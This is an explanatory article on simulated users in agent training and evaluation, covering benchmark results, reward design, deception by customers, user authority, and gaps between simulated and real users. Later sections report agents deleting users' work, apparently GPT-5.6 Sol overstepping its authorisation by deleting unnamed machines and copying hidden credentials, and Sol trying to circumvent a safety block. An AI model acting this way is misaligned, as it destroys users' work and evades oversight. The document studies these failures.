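| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
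|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 41.7 | 89.3 / 39.5 | 90.7 / 45.1 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 / 12.0 | 16.9 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 26.7 / 8.8 | 14.7 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b | 77.8 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 36.8 | 57.3 / 32.3 | 69.4 / 37.6 | 69.9 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 20.4 | 41.0 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 14.7 | 47.5 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 16.4 |

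Tangents reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to the cooperative customer. The corresponding reductions were about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience.

The tangential customer is simulated with a randomly chosen persona and brings up that persona's interests while booking. It complains if the agent ignores them. Agents often lost track of the task as a result. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235b failed to make a required booking 189 times, compared with 59 with the cooperative customer. GPT-4.1-nano received the most complaints, and the share of its MultiWOZ conversations that failed by running out of steps rose from 15% to 44%.

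To produce incomplete messages, the simulator either imitates terse fragments from real chat logs, such as "Book train, 2", or cuts a message off partway through. The state tracker counts whatever was cut off as unsent, so the customer provides it later. Incomplete messages led the agents to invent names for tool inputs, especially on MultiWOZ, where they have to look up each tool's documentation. Such errors almost never happened on τ-bench, which puts the documentation in the agent's prompt.

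The customer who wants unavailable services has three extra requests that the tools can't fulfil, such as a hotel room with a garden view. In response, GPT-4.1-mini fetched the same documentation again, apparently looking for a tool that didn't exist. Qwen3-235b made up tool results about once per MultiWOZ conversation, roughly three times as often as with the cooperative customer.

The impatient customer gets angry when the agent reports a failure, or when she has provided all the information and still has no result. Each of these events makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst she stays cynical. She may insult the agent, threaten legal action or tell it to hurry up. All five agents apologised far more often to impatient customers, and Shim and colleagues argue that this used up steps and made the weaker agents fail. GPT-4.1-nano doesn't fit that explanation well, because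 it apologised in 36% of its messages to impatient MultiWOZ customers and still did slightly better than with cooperative ones.

Each agent had 30 steps, counting tool calls and messages, so the limit could have caused part of the drop in success. Shim and colleagues tested this by giving two of the agents 50 steps on MultiWOZ. Qwen3-30b's success rate with tangential customers rose from 27.2% to 34.6%, still well below its 47.8% with cooperative ones.

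They also compared their scripted customers with ones that were only told in their prompt how to behave. When the customer both digressed and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 87.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with the prompted version and 76.1% with the scripted one. Human annotators judged the scripted behaviour more realistic in about 70% of comparisons, but they were comparing the two simulators with each other, not with real customers.

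Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, to imitate 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations, all with cooperative simulated customers. It then succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative customers but only 61.2% with those who wanted unavailable services. Training on the same number of conversations, 60% of them with difficult customers, raised these rates to 93.5% and 85.7%. They used the same simulator for training and testing, so the gain may partly reflect the model's familiarity with its scripts.

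### Whether every task should be solvable

Shim and colleagues take care to make sure that even the rudest customer provides every fact the agent needs. If a customer never gives her travel date, the agent can't book the right train, however skilled it is. Because every conversation contains the necessary information, the researchers can attribute a lower score to the customer's behaviour and the agent's handling of it. In training, this also keeps the agent from losing reward over something it couldn't have known.

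But it also makes the angry customer behave strangely. The ending verifier's instructions allow her to walk out in anger, but if any facts are still missing, the system first adds them to her message. An agent that trains with her can learn that she will always provide the information, however badly it treats her. Real customers hang up, can't find their booking number or never answer the question. The agent gets no practice at noticing that a conversation is about to fail, or at telling the customer what to have ready when she calls back.

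The guarantee can remove normal conversations. The check rejected 37 of 1,230 sampled conversations, including 10 in which the customer had left out something that would have been unnatural to mention. For example, a traveller whose first choice of flight was available had no reason to mention her second choice. Shim and colleagues argue that the reruns are justified because such details belong in conversations where they become relevant. That is reasonable for a test of backup plans, but it makes easy conversations slightly rarer.

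They also removed the agent's option to transfer the customer to a human, along with the eight τ-bench tasks where a transfer was the right outcome. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini had transferred 17 cooperative customers, 58 who wanted unavailable services and 87 impatient ones. Leaving the option in would have made it hard to measure anything else. But transferring a furious customer is sometimes good service, and an agent can't learn when to do it if the option is missing.

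Laban and colleagues accept a similar limitation. Their simulated user always provides enough information by the end and never gives up in frustration, so they call the simulation a "benign testing ground" and expect larger losses with real users. This is plausible, although real users also help in ways the simulated user doesn't, such as giving three facts at once or correcting a wrong assumption.

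For GRPO, why a customer leaves matters more than how often. The agent learns nothing useful from her departure if she leaves in every attempt or at random. But if she leaves because the agent asked for her address three times, attempts that avoid the repetition will score higher, and the agent can learn from the difference. A simulator could keep every task solvable for an agent that behaves reasonably and still let the customer leave when an agent behaves unreasonably. The developer would then have to decide how much patience is reasonable, preferably from records of when real customers leave.

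### What a turn limit teaches about bothering people

A simulated customer who never leaves also has unlimited time. In τ-bench and in Shim and colleagues' experiments, an agent that completes a task gets the same credit whether it asks two questions or ten. A turn limit penalizes extra questions only if they push the agent past the limit, in which case it fails the whole task.

A simple formula makes the incentive clear. Let s be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, let q be the number of questions it asks, and let c be a charge for each question:

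r = s − c × q

An extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than c, the penalty per question. Suppose that five more questions would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%. An agent rewarded only for success should ask all five, because c is zero and any improvement is enough. If c is 0.01, the five questions would add 0.01 to the expected reward for success but incur a total penalty of 0.05, so the agent should make the booking without asking them.

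The step limit doesn't distinguish between the agent's time and the customer's either. Asking a customer for a hotel's ID takes one step, and so does looking it up. Shim and colleagues have to forbid the question in their MultiWOZ prompt and tell the agent to find IDs with its tools. They also warn the agent that the conversation will end after 16 turns, which may encourage it to hurry but doesn't make it prefer a lookup to a question.

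Their impatient customer is only a partial remedy. She gets angry about delays only after she has provided every fact, so a long series of questions before then doesn't anger her. After that, even a question the company's rules require, such as whether she agrees to the booking, counts as a delay. Her anger also doesn't directly affect the score.

A penalty for asking questions would have to treat requests for consent separately. τ-bench's scoring does not take consent into account, so an agent penalized for every question could raise its reward by no longer asking for permission.

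## Whether the simulated user tells the truth and what it may authorise

Most simulated customers are honest by default, because the simulator is supposed to follow its hidden instruction. If the instruction says that a customer ordered a lamp last week, the shop's records normally show the order. An agent can therefore accept every customer's claim throughout training and lose almost no reward.

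Real shops also hear from people who lie that a parcel never arrived, and from people who honestly misremember. An agent working for a shop has to decide whom to believe. It also has to know what a customer can authorise, because even an honest customer can't waive the shop's rules. Agents can deceive users too, particularly when the user's approval counts as reward.

### False claims and pressure

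A task's writer can tell the simulator to claim something that the records contradict. The simulator can also say false things by accident, as Mehri and colleagues' simulated customer did when it made up credit card details that the agent had asked for. These accidents give the agent poor practice in dealing with dishonest people. The answer key is based on the customer described in the instruction, so whether believing the made-up details helps or hurts the agent's score is largely luck.

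A simulated user can press for an exception without lying. The distressed τ²-bench customer who wanted to postpone his basic economy flights may have been telling the whole truth. The agent was expected to refuse however sad his story was, so it didn't have to decide whether to believe him. Tasks like this are useful for teaching an agent to keep to a rule under pressure, but they don't teach it to judge whether a user's claim is true.

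An agent needs to judge whether a customer's claim is true only when the rules make the outcome depend on it. Even then, the records may show the answer, as they would have if Mia Li had misstated when she booked her ticket. An agent in such an environment can do well by always trusting the database over the customer.

An agent can also check a user's claimed identity. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents with simulated users, lists user authentication among the sub-tasks in the agent part of ACEBench, a test of tool use. But a simulated user whose instructions include its name and zip code will pass an identity check every time, so an agent that never meets an impostor has little reason to treat the check as more than a formality.

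Records can't show whether a vase arrived broken, whether a passenger was ill on the day of his flight, or what an employee promised him on the phone. In a simulation, the task's writer decides whether such things are true, and therefore how often customers lie.

### How the share of honest customers changes the agent

Suppose a customer says that a vase arrived broken and asks for a refund, and the agent has no way to check. Let refunding a false claim cost 4 and refusing a true one cost 1. These numbers are only an illustration, and a shop that cared more about goodwill would choose others. If p is the chance that the customer is honest, then

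expected cost of granting = 4 × (1 − p)

expected cost of refusing = 1 × p

Granting is cheaper when 4(1 − p) < p, which means when p is above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

An agent that can't tell honest customers from dishonest ones has to treat them all alike, and the mix of customers in training determines how. If 99% of the training customers are honest, granting a refund costs 0.04 per claim on average and refusing costs 0.99, so the agent should learn to grant every refund. If only 60% of the real customers who make this claim are honest, granting every refund will cost an average of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 per claim, while refusing every refund would cost 0.6.

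Training with 50% honest customers has the opposite effect. Granting a refund then costs 2 per claim on average and refusing costs 0.5, so the agent should learn to refuse. If 95% of real customers are honest, it will turn away 95 honest people in every 100 claims, at an average cost of 0.95 per claim. Granting every refund would have cost 0.2 per claim.

All this assumes the reward reflects the costs. A pass-or-fail reward like τ-bench's gives 0 both for refunding a false claim and for refusing a true one, so the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

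Giving the two errors different penalties in the reward doesn't fix this if the algorithm is GRPO. If the agent attempts a task with a dishonest customer four times and grants the refund twice, the rewards are −4, −4, 0 and 0. Their mean is −2 and their standard deviation is 2, so each refund gets an advantage of −1. With an honest customer and the same split, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and each refund gets an advantage of +1. Dividing by the standard deviation erases the difference between a penalty of 4 and a penalty of 1. If 60% of the tasks have honest customers, the updates will favour granting, although refusing would earn a higher average reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives advantages of −2 and +0.5, which restores the ratio of 4 to 1 and the threshold of 0.8.

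The agent can do much better if it can check the customer's claim. Suppose it can ask for a photograph, which supports the claim for 90% of honest customers and 10% of dishonest ones. Out of 100 claims, 60 of them honest, an agent that pays only when the photograph supports the claim will pay 4 dishonest customers and refuse 6 honest ones. The total cost is 4 × 4 + 6 = 22, compared with 60 for refusing everyone and 160 for paying everyone.

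An agent that trains with 99% honest customers has no reason to learn this. Out of 1,000 customers, the photograph would fail to support 99 honest ones and 9 dishonest ones. A customer without a supporting photograph would still have a 92% chance of being honest, which is above the threshold, so the agent should pay her anyway. The photograph never changes the decision, and if asking for it uses a step, training will discourage the agent from asking.

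With 50% honest customers, the photograph changes the decision whenever it contradicts the agent's first guess, so the agent learns to ask for it and follow it. This habit also works if 95% of real customers are honest, when it costs 11.5 per 100 claims, compared with 20 for paying everyone. Training with too many dishonest customers is therefore safer than training with too few, provided the agent can check what they say. If it can't, the extra dishonest customers teach it to refuse honest ones.

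The simulated liars would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If the simulator gives them a recognisable style, the agent can learn to detect the style and ignore the photograph.

### Tests with hostile users

OpenAI tests its models against simulated users who try to get around the models' instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model the company trained with reinforcement learning to discover new attacks. In one set of tests, the attacker plays a user who tries to bypass constraints set by higher-priority messages with a single message. OpenAI also uses this approach in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra withstood 99.99% of such attempts.

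This score is nearly perfect, but the test doesn't require the model to judge anyone's honesty, only to follow the higher-priority message whatever the user says. An agent could pass while accepting every false claim about a broken vase, because refunding a broken vase is consistent with its instructions.

A dishonest customer can also call back after a refusal. If an agent correctly refuses a false claim 90% of the time, and calls are independent, a customer who calls eight times has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of getting the refund at least once. Yao and colleagues measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. In their 2024 experiments, agents such as GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%.

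OpenAI applies the same principle to attackers who adapt over several messages. A model gets credit only if it withholds unsafe help in all of a given number of attacks. GRPO, in contrast, gives each rollout its own reward, so an agent that decides correctly nine times in ten already earns most of the available reward.

### Who can command, permit, forbid or revoke

The table shows who has which powers in a typical customer-service environment like τ-bench's.

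| | Command | Permit | Forbid | Revoke permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, through its written rules | Requires steps such as asking for an explicit yes | Lists the changes that customers can have | Rules out others, such as modifying a basic economy ticket | Can't, because the rules stay fixed during the conversation |
| Simulated customer | Can request any change that the rules allow | Can agree to a change | Can decline one | Can in principle, but a fixed goal gives her no reason to |
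| Tools | No | No | Return an error for some forbidden calls | No |
| Human staff | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Nobody in the table can grant an exception, whereas a supervisor in a real shop can waive a fee or accept a late return. The agent in the simulation can at most transfer the customer to a human, and then the conversation ends before anyone answers.

This absence affects how an agent treats claims of authority. If a simulated customer says that a supervisor has already approved her late return, believing her can never help the agent, because the environment has no supervisor. In the earlier calculation, this is the case with 0% honest customers. The agent may learn to dismiss all such claims, and then refuse real customers who have approval. A developer could note a supervisor's approval in some customers' records but not in others, so that the agent would have to check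 the record.

Withdrawing permission is also difficult in these conversations. A customer might approve a return and then notice that she picked the wrong item. The agent can make several tool calls before her next turn, and she doesn't see any of them. The agent therefore gets little practice at stopping partway through a job when the customer changes her mind.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company's models should behave, similarly rank the parties a model takes instructions from. OpenAI puts its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Anthropic generally places the most trust in itself, then in operators (businesses that build on its models), then in users, although this order isn't strict. The shop's written rules take the place of the developer's or operator's instructions.

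Anthropic's scheme is more flexible than the simulated shop. An operator can give users more latitude, such as by telling the model to believe what they say about their profession. It can also limit what the model does for users, but it can't make the model work against their basic interests. An agent trained in a simulated shop where the written rules always take priority gets no practice with either situation.

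### When the customer also has tools

In the telecom part of τ²-bench, both the simulated customer and the agent can call tools, according to *MUA-RL*. The customer's tools work on a simulated phone, so if the SIM card needs reseating, the agent has to ask her to do it and wait for her to report what happened.

Barres and colleagues found that agents did much worse when they had to work through the customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

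The agent has no tool that could override the customer's control over her phone, so it doesn't need to respect that control. Telecom support is therefore good practice in giving directions, but not in restraint. If the simulated customer presses whatever button the agent names, the agent can also succeed without warning her about what the button does. A real customer might want to know whether a reset will erase her photos before she agrees to it.

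Restraint matters more when the user and the agent can change the same thing.

### OpenAI's "user model"

A programmer may continue to edit a project while a coding agent is working on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits partway through a task. Even an ordinary request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" may lead an agent to run a command that permanently deletes someone's work.

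OpenAI's remedy was to add a simulated programmer to reinforcement learning. This "user model" made edits that conflicted with what the agent was doing, and the agent received a reward if it didn't revert them during the rollout.

OpenAI's description is only a few sentences long. It doesn't specify whether the user model was a language model, how it chose its edits, whether it could exchange messages with the agent, or how OpenAI weighted the reward for leaving the edits alone against the reward for finishing the task. It is still rare direct evidence that a leading laboratory has used a simulated user in reinforcement learning, and it describes the behaviour that earned the reward.

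The user model exercises authority differently from a simulated customer. Mia Li's agent asks a question and waits for a yes, whereas the coding agent finds a changed line and has to infer that someone wanted it that way and that it shouldn't undo the change. Much of the authority people exercise at work is unspoken like this, and a simulator that only writes messages would have difficulty reproducing it.

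The reward is based on the assumption that users want to keep their edits. They usually do, but a programmer who deleted a function by accident might want it back, and an edit might break the feature she asked the agent to build. In these cases the agent should probably point out the conflict and ask. An agent that asks gets the same reward for not reverting as one that silently works around the problem.

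OpenAI used the same user model for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and again for GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions extra prompting in the Codex command-line program, intended to make the model ask the user about conflicting edits before it proceeds.

### Scores for leaving users' work alone

OpenAI built a test to check whether the training had worked. It measures how well a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions, and higher scores are better. The later scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card.

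| Model | Score | Relevant training or prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Released before OpenAI reported the user model |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Released before OpenAI reported the user model |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | User model |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | User model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | User model and extra prompting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Extra prompting |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 in its own card, 0.88 in the next | Extra prompting, and training to undo its own changes while protecting simulated user work |
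| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Training for the same purpose, without extra cautious prompting |

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the rise from 66% to 88% in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, but says the remaining 12% is still reason to worry. A harder test supports his caution. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI trained agents to revert their own changes after a long rollout while leaving a simulated user's work alone. This is harder than leaving everything alone because the agent has to remember which changes it made. On long, challenging tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases and reverted its own changes perfectly in 1%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 57% and 52%.

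GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the headline test but 0.08 on the other, so the headline score is a poor guide to how well an agent cleans up after itself. An agent can also get a good avoidance score by doing very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card adds a stricter measure that requires both avoidance and correct completion of the task. On this measure, Sol's score falls from 0.83 to 0.44 and GPT-5.5's from 0.88 to 0.44.

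### Whether the user model caused the improvement

The scores are consistent with the idea that practice with a user model helps, but they don't establish it. Each row in the table is a different model, with other training changes that could also affect how it treats files. The score had already risen by 0.04 between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex. It rose by 0.05 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI reported a user model, and by only 0.01 with the next one.

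The largest increase, of 0.12, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also reported extra prompting. The GPT-5.6 card confirms that OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with prompts meant to keep this score high. A model that overwrites less because it was prompted to be careful may have learned little from the user model. Sol's 0.83 without those prompts is therefore more impressive than it looks next to GPT-5.5's 0.90. It suggests that training can account for much of a high score, but doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

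The comparison between cards is also shaky. OpenAI publishes these scores without margins of error and warns that the values for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from earlier values. GPT-5.5's avoidance score changed by only 0.02 between cards, but other scores changed much more. In tests of mental health conversations with adversarial simulated users, it scored 0.981 in its own card and 0.820 in the GPT-5.6 card.

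A convincing experiment would train three copies of one model that differ only in the user model, and test them without extra prompting. The first would encounter no conflicting edits. The second would encounter them but earn reward only for the task, and the third would also earn reward for leaving the edits alone. Comparing the second and third would show whether the agent needs the additional reward or learns enough just from having another person in its workspace.

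### Asking before acting

An agent can respect a user's authority by leaving their edits alone and by asking before it does something consequential. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to pause for the user's approval while operating a computer. OpenAI sets some rules for high-risk actions itself, and developers can adapt others in their own instructions. Because the rules are in the prompt, OpenAI can change them quickly without retraining the model.

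Models score highly on OpenAI's direct test of this behaviour. Every model from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and between 0.91 and 0.94 for general confirmations. There is little sign of a trend, since the scores were already close to the maximum.

The Astra card includes a much harder test, in which OpenAI put models into realistic workplace software for tasks such as messaging and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of cases with a bad outcome, first without and then with the confirmation policy in the prompt.

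| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 / 8.0 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 / 7.4 | 6.8 / 4.3 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions. On a harder test designed to cause mistakes, it made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of relevant cases without the policy and 7.4% with it, though these aren't rates to expect in ordinary use. An agent can know that it should ask before a purchase and still fail to recognise a situation that calls for asking.

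Comparing the two columns also gives some evidence of what lowered the rates. Adding the policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, so the written rules clearly helped. The policy made little difference for Astra because its rate was already low without it. Astra's training must account for most of its advantage over Sol in that comparison, but OpenAI changed many things at once. It describes improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to grading in reinforcement learning, as well as specific training to be careful with consequential actions. How much of this involved simulated users isn't public.

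### Acting beyond what the user wanted

Avoiding overwrites of users' work is too narrow a measure of respect for their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 at leaving users' work alone, even without the cautious prompts. But OpenAI reports in the same system card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates were low.

In the clearest example, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol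 searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine.

In both cases, the user gave a command and Sol did more than it allowed. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to models treating an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. The user model doesn't obviously train against this. It protects edits that the agent comes across, whereas the virtual machine case required the agent to notice that permission to delete three things doesn't extend to three others. Training would come closer to addressing the problem if the simulated user authorised a narrow action that turned out to be impossible in the environment.

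OpenAI estimated how common these actions were without simulating a user. It gave GPT-5.5 and Sol the same beginnings of real coding sessions by its employees, had each model continue them, and used another model to label the results. Sol produced more actions at severity level 3, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size, which makes the difference between the two models fairly credible.

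Although the users were real, the tools in these continuations were simulated. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick out the original session from a pair, Sol chose the simulated continuation 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The method also can't show what the employee would have said next, such as "stop", so it is better for finding overreach than for testing how an agent responds to correction.

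OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort contributed to the increase, and observed stronger effects when prompts emphasised persistence. This is plausible, because rewarding an agent only for finishing a task encourages it to keep going when it meets an obstacle. But the comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5 doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, just as the avoidance scores don't isolate the effect of the user model.

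OpenAI found less overreach in Astra than in Sol. In a similar simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI separately tested what each model did just after a second model had blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of rollouts, and Astra never did. OpenAI built that test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have learned it directly.

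More restraint has a drawback for users. OpenAI says in its developer guide that Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. This can make it stop when a user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. OpenAI also tests for the opposite of Sol's fault, where an agent avoids a task by asking for confirmation it doesn't need. Training against both faults would require a simulated user who objects when the agent exceeds its permission and loses patience when it asks for permission it already has.

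## How simulated users differ from real people

The most direct way to check a simulated customer is to put a person in its place and change nothing else. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The study recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read a customer's hidden instruction and then chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, so any consistent difference between the conversations should come from who played the customer.

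The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance with simulated users and its performance with real people. The studies in this section measure this gap by testing agents without training any, so they can show what training with simulated users leaves out, but not how much worse that makes the agent.

### How people write to an agent

In one retail task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The agent caused some of the extra turns, because it failed to identify the person on its first attempt even though he had given the same name and zip code as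 GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues counted such habits across all the conversations. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, and people did so in 7.3% of theirs. While trying to identify itself in another retail task, GPT-4o wrote "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today".

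Simulators tended to give information sooner than people did. On a subset of 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, while GPT-5-mini put 43% there. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a user, included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

People and simulators also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the person typed "Wrong reservation" twice without explaining. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised for not knowing which booking was right and asked the agent to help find it. In the same message, it told the agent to add three bags to the booking the agent had just questioned. Across the study, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

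That last comparison is shaky because the software works by matching words. It counts "instead" as a sign of a new approach, so a person who wants the same luggage "in red instead" can add to the total even when nothing has gone wrong. The counts of emotional and accusing words have a similar problem because they cover every message, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same habits when it compared GPT-4o with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o used polite words in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people. It asked questions in 18.8% of its messages, compared with 9.8% for people overall and only 4.3% for Nigerian participants. But its messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words against 11.2 to 14.8 for the different groups. Excessive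 politeness therefore seems to be a more consistent difference than excessive length.

The people in both studies were also playing a part. They were paid to act out someone else's errand and lost nothing if a refund went wrong. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the conversations, and kept only those in which the participant seemed to follow the role and answer the survey responsibly. One of the researchers judged 51 of the same conversations. GPT-5 rejected 15 of them, including 6 that the researcher would have kept. The screening probably removed some confused or careless participants, who would have been among the hardest customers to serve. Real customers may therefore differ from simulators by more than these studies measured.

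### An index of resemblance

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into one number, the User-Sim Index. For each habit, they compare the simulator's figure M with the human figure H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is twice the smaller percentage divided by the sum of the two, multiplied by 100, so equal percentages score 100. For short messages, GPT-4o's 1.0% and people's 29.0% give 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 = 6.7. For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give 47.6.

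Averaging the habits within four groups produces the first four parts of the index: style, information, clarification and reaction to errors. The fifth part measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people. The sixth measures whether the simulator rates conversations as people do. The index is the plain average:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + 100 × (1 − rating error)) / 6

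Rating error is the average distance between the model's survey answers and the participants' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index, with those the three groups of people got when compared with one another.

| Part | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
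| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Calibration | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 on the index. It includes the use of long dashes, which appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages on the 50-task subset and 1.7% of people's. Dashes make a simulator easy to recognise, but training with a simulated customer who overuses them is unlikely to make an agent serve people worse. Early disclosure seems much more likely to matter in training, yet it has no more weight in the index than style does.

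More capable models weren't generally better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, both well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Scores tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or other characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

A simulator can predict an agent's success well without closely resembling people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet best predicted how often this agent succeeds with people. Its calibration error of 0.081 was the lowest of all 31 simulators and equal to the average error between groups of people. But its index was only 60.3, which ranked 28th, so a developer who chose a simulator by its index would have passed it over.

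### Calibration error

Comparing average success rates can hide large differences between simulated users and real people. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with simulated users, but on 70% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with people. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, both averages are 55%, so the simulator appears to match people exactly.

Calibration error, which Seshadri and colleagues adapted from research on whether classifiers are overconfident, measures the difference at each level of difficulty before averaging:

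calibration error = Σ w_i × |s_i(people) − s_i(simulated)|

Here s_i is the success rate at difficulty level *i*, and w_i is that level's share of the conversations. In the example, the error is 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.2. The simulator is off by 20 percentage points at both levels, in opposite directions.

Seshadri and colleagues measured the difficulty of all 115 retail tasks by running each one five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then chose three tasks at each level from zero to five successes, for a total of 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%. Each participant did four of these tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that these wouldn't influence how people wrote.

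The agent's average success rate with American participants was 45.2%, close to 50%, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

The surprisingly good result on the hardest tasks may be partly due to how those tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, and this method would then classify the task as impossible. When people try such a task, the result will look like an improvement even if they behave exactly like the simulator. Selection explains much less of the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

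Small samples also inflate calibration error, because chance differences in either direction count as mismatches. A group of 40 participants produces about 160 conversations, or 27 per difficulty level. If the true success rates lie between 20% and 80%, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still show an error of roughly 6 to 8 points. When Zhou and colleagues compared people with people, the error was still about 8 points.

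### Whether simulators make tasks easier

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. Their agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with the four models trained to imitate users or characters. The researchers attribute the lower success rates to those four models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour.

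Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulated customer made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were with people, but the hardest tasks look harder. For one large group of participants, American speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate was 50.6%, almost the same as in simulation.

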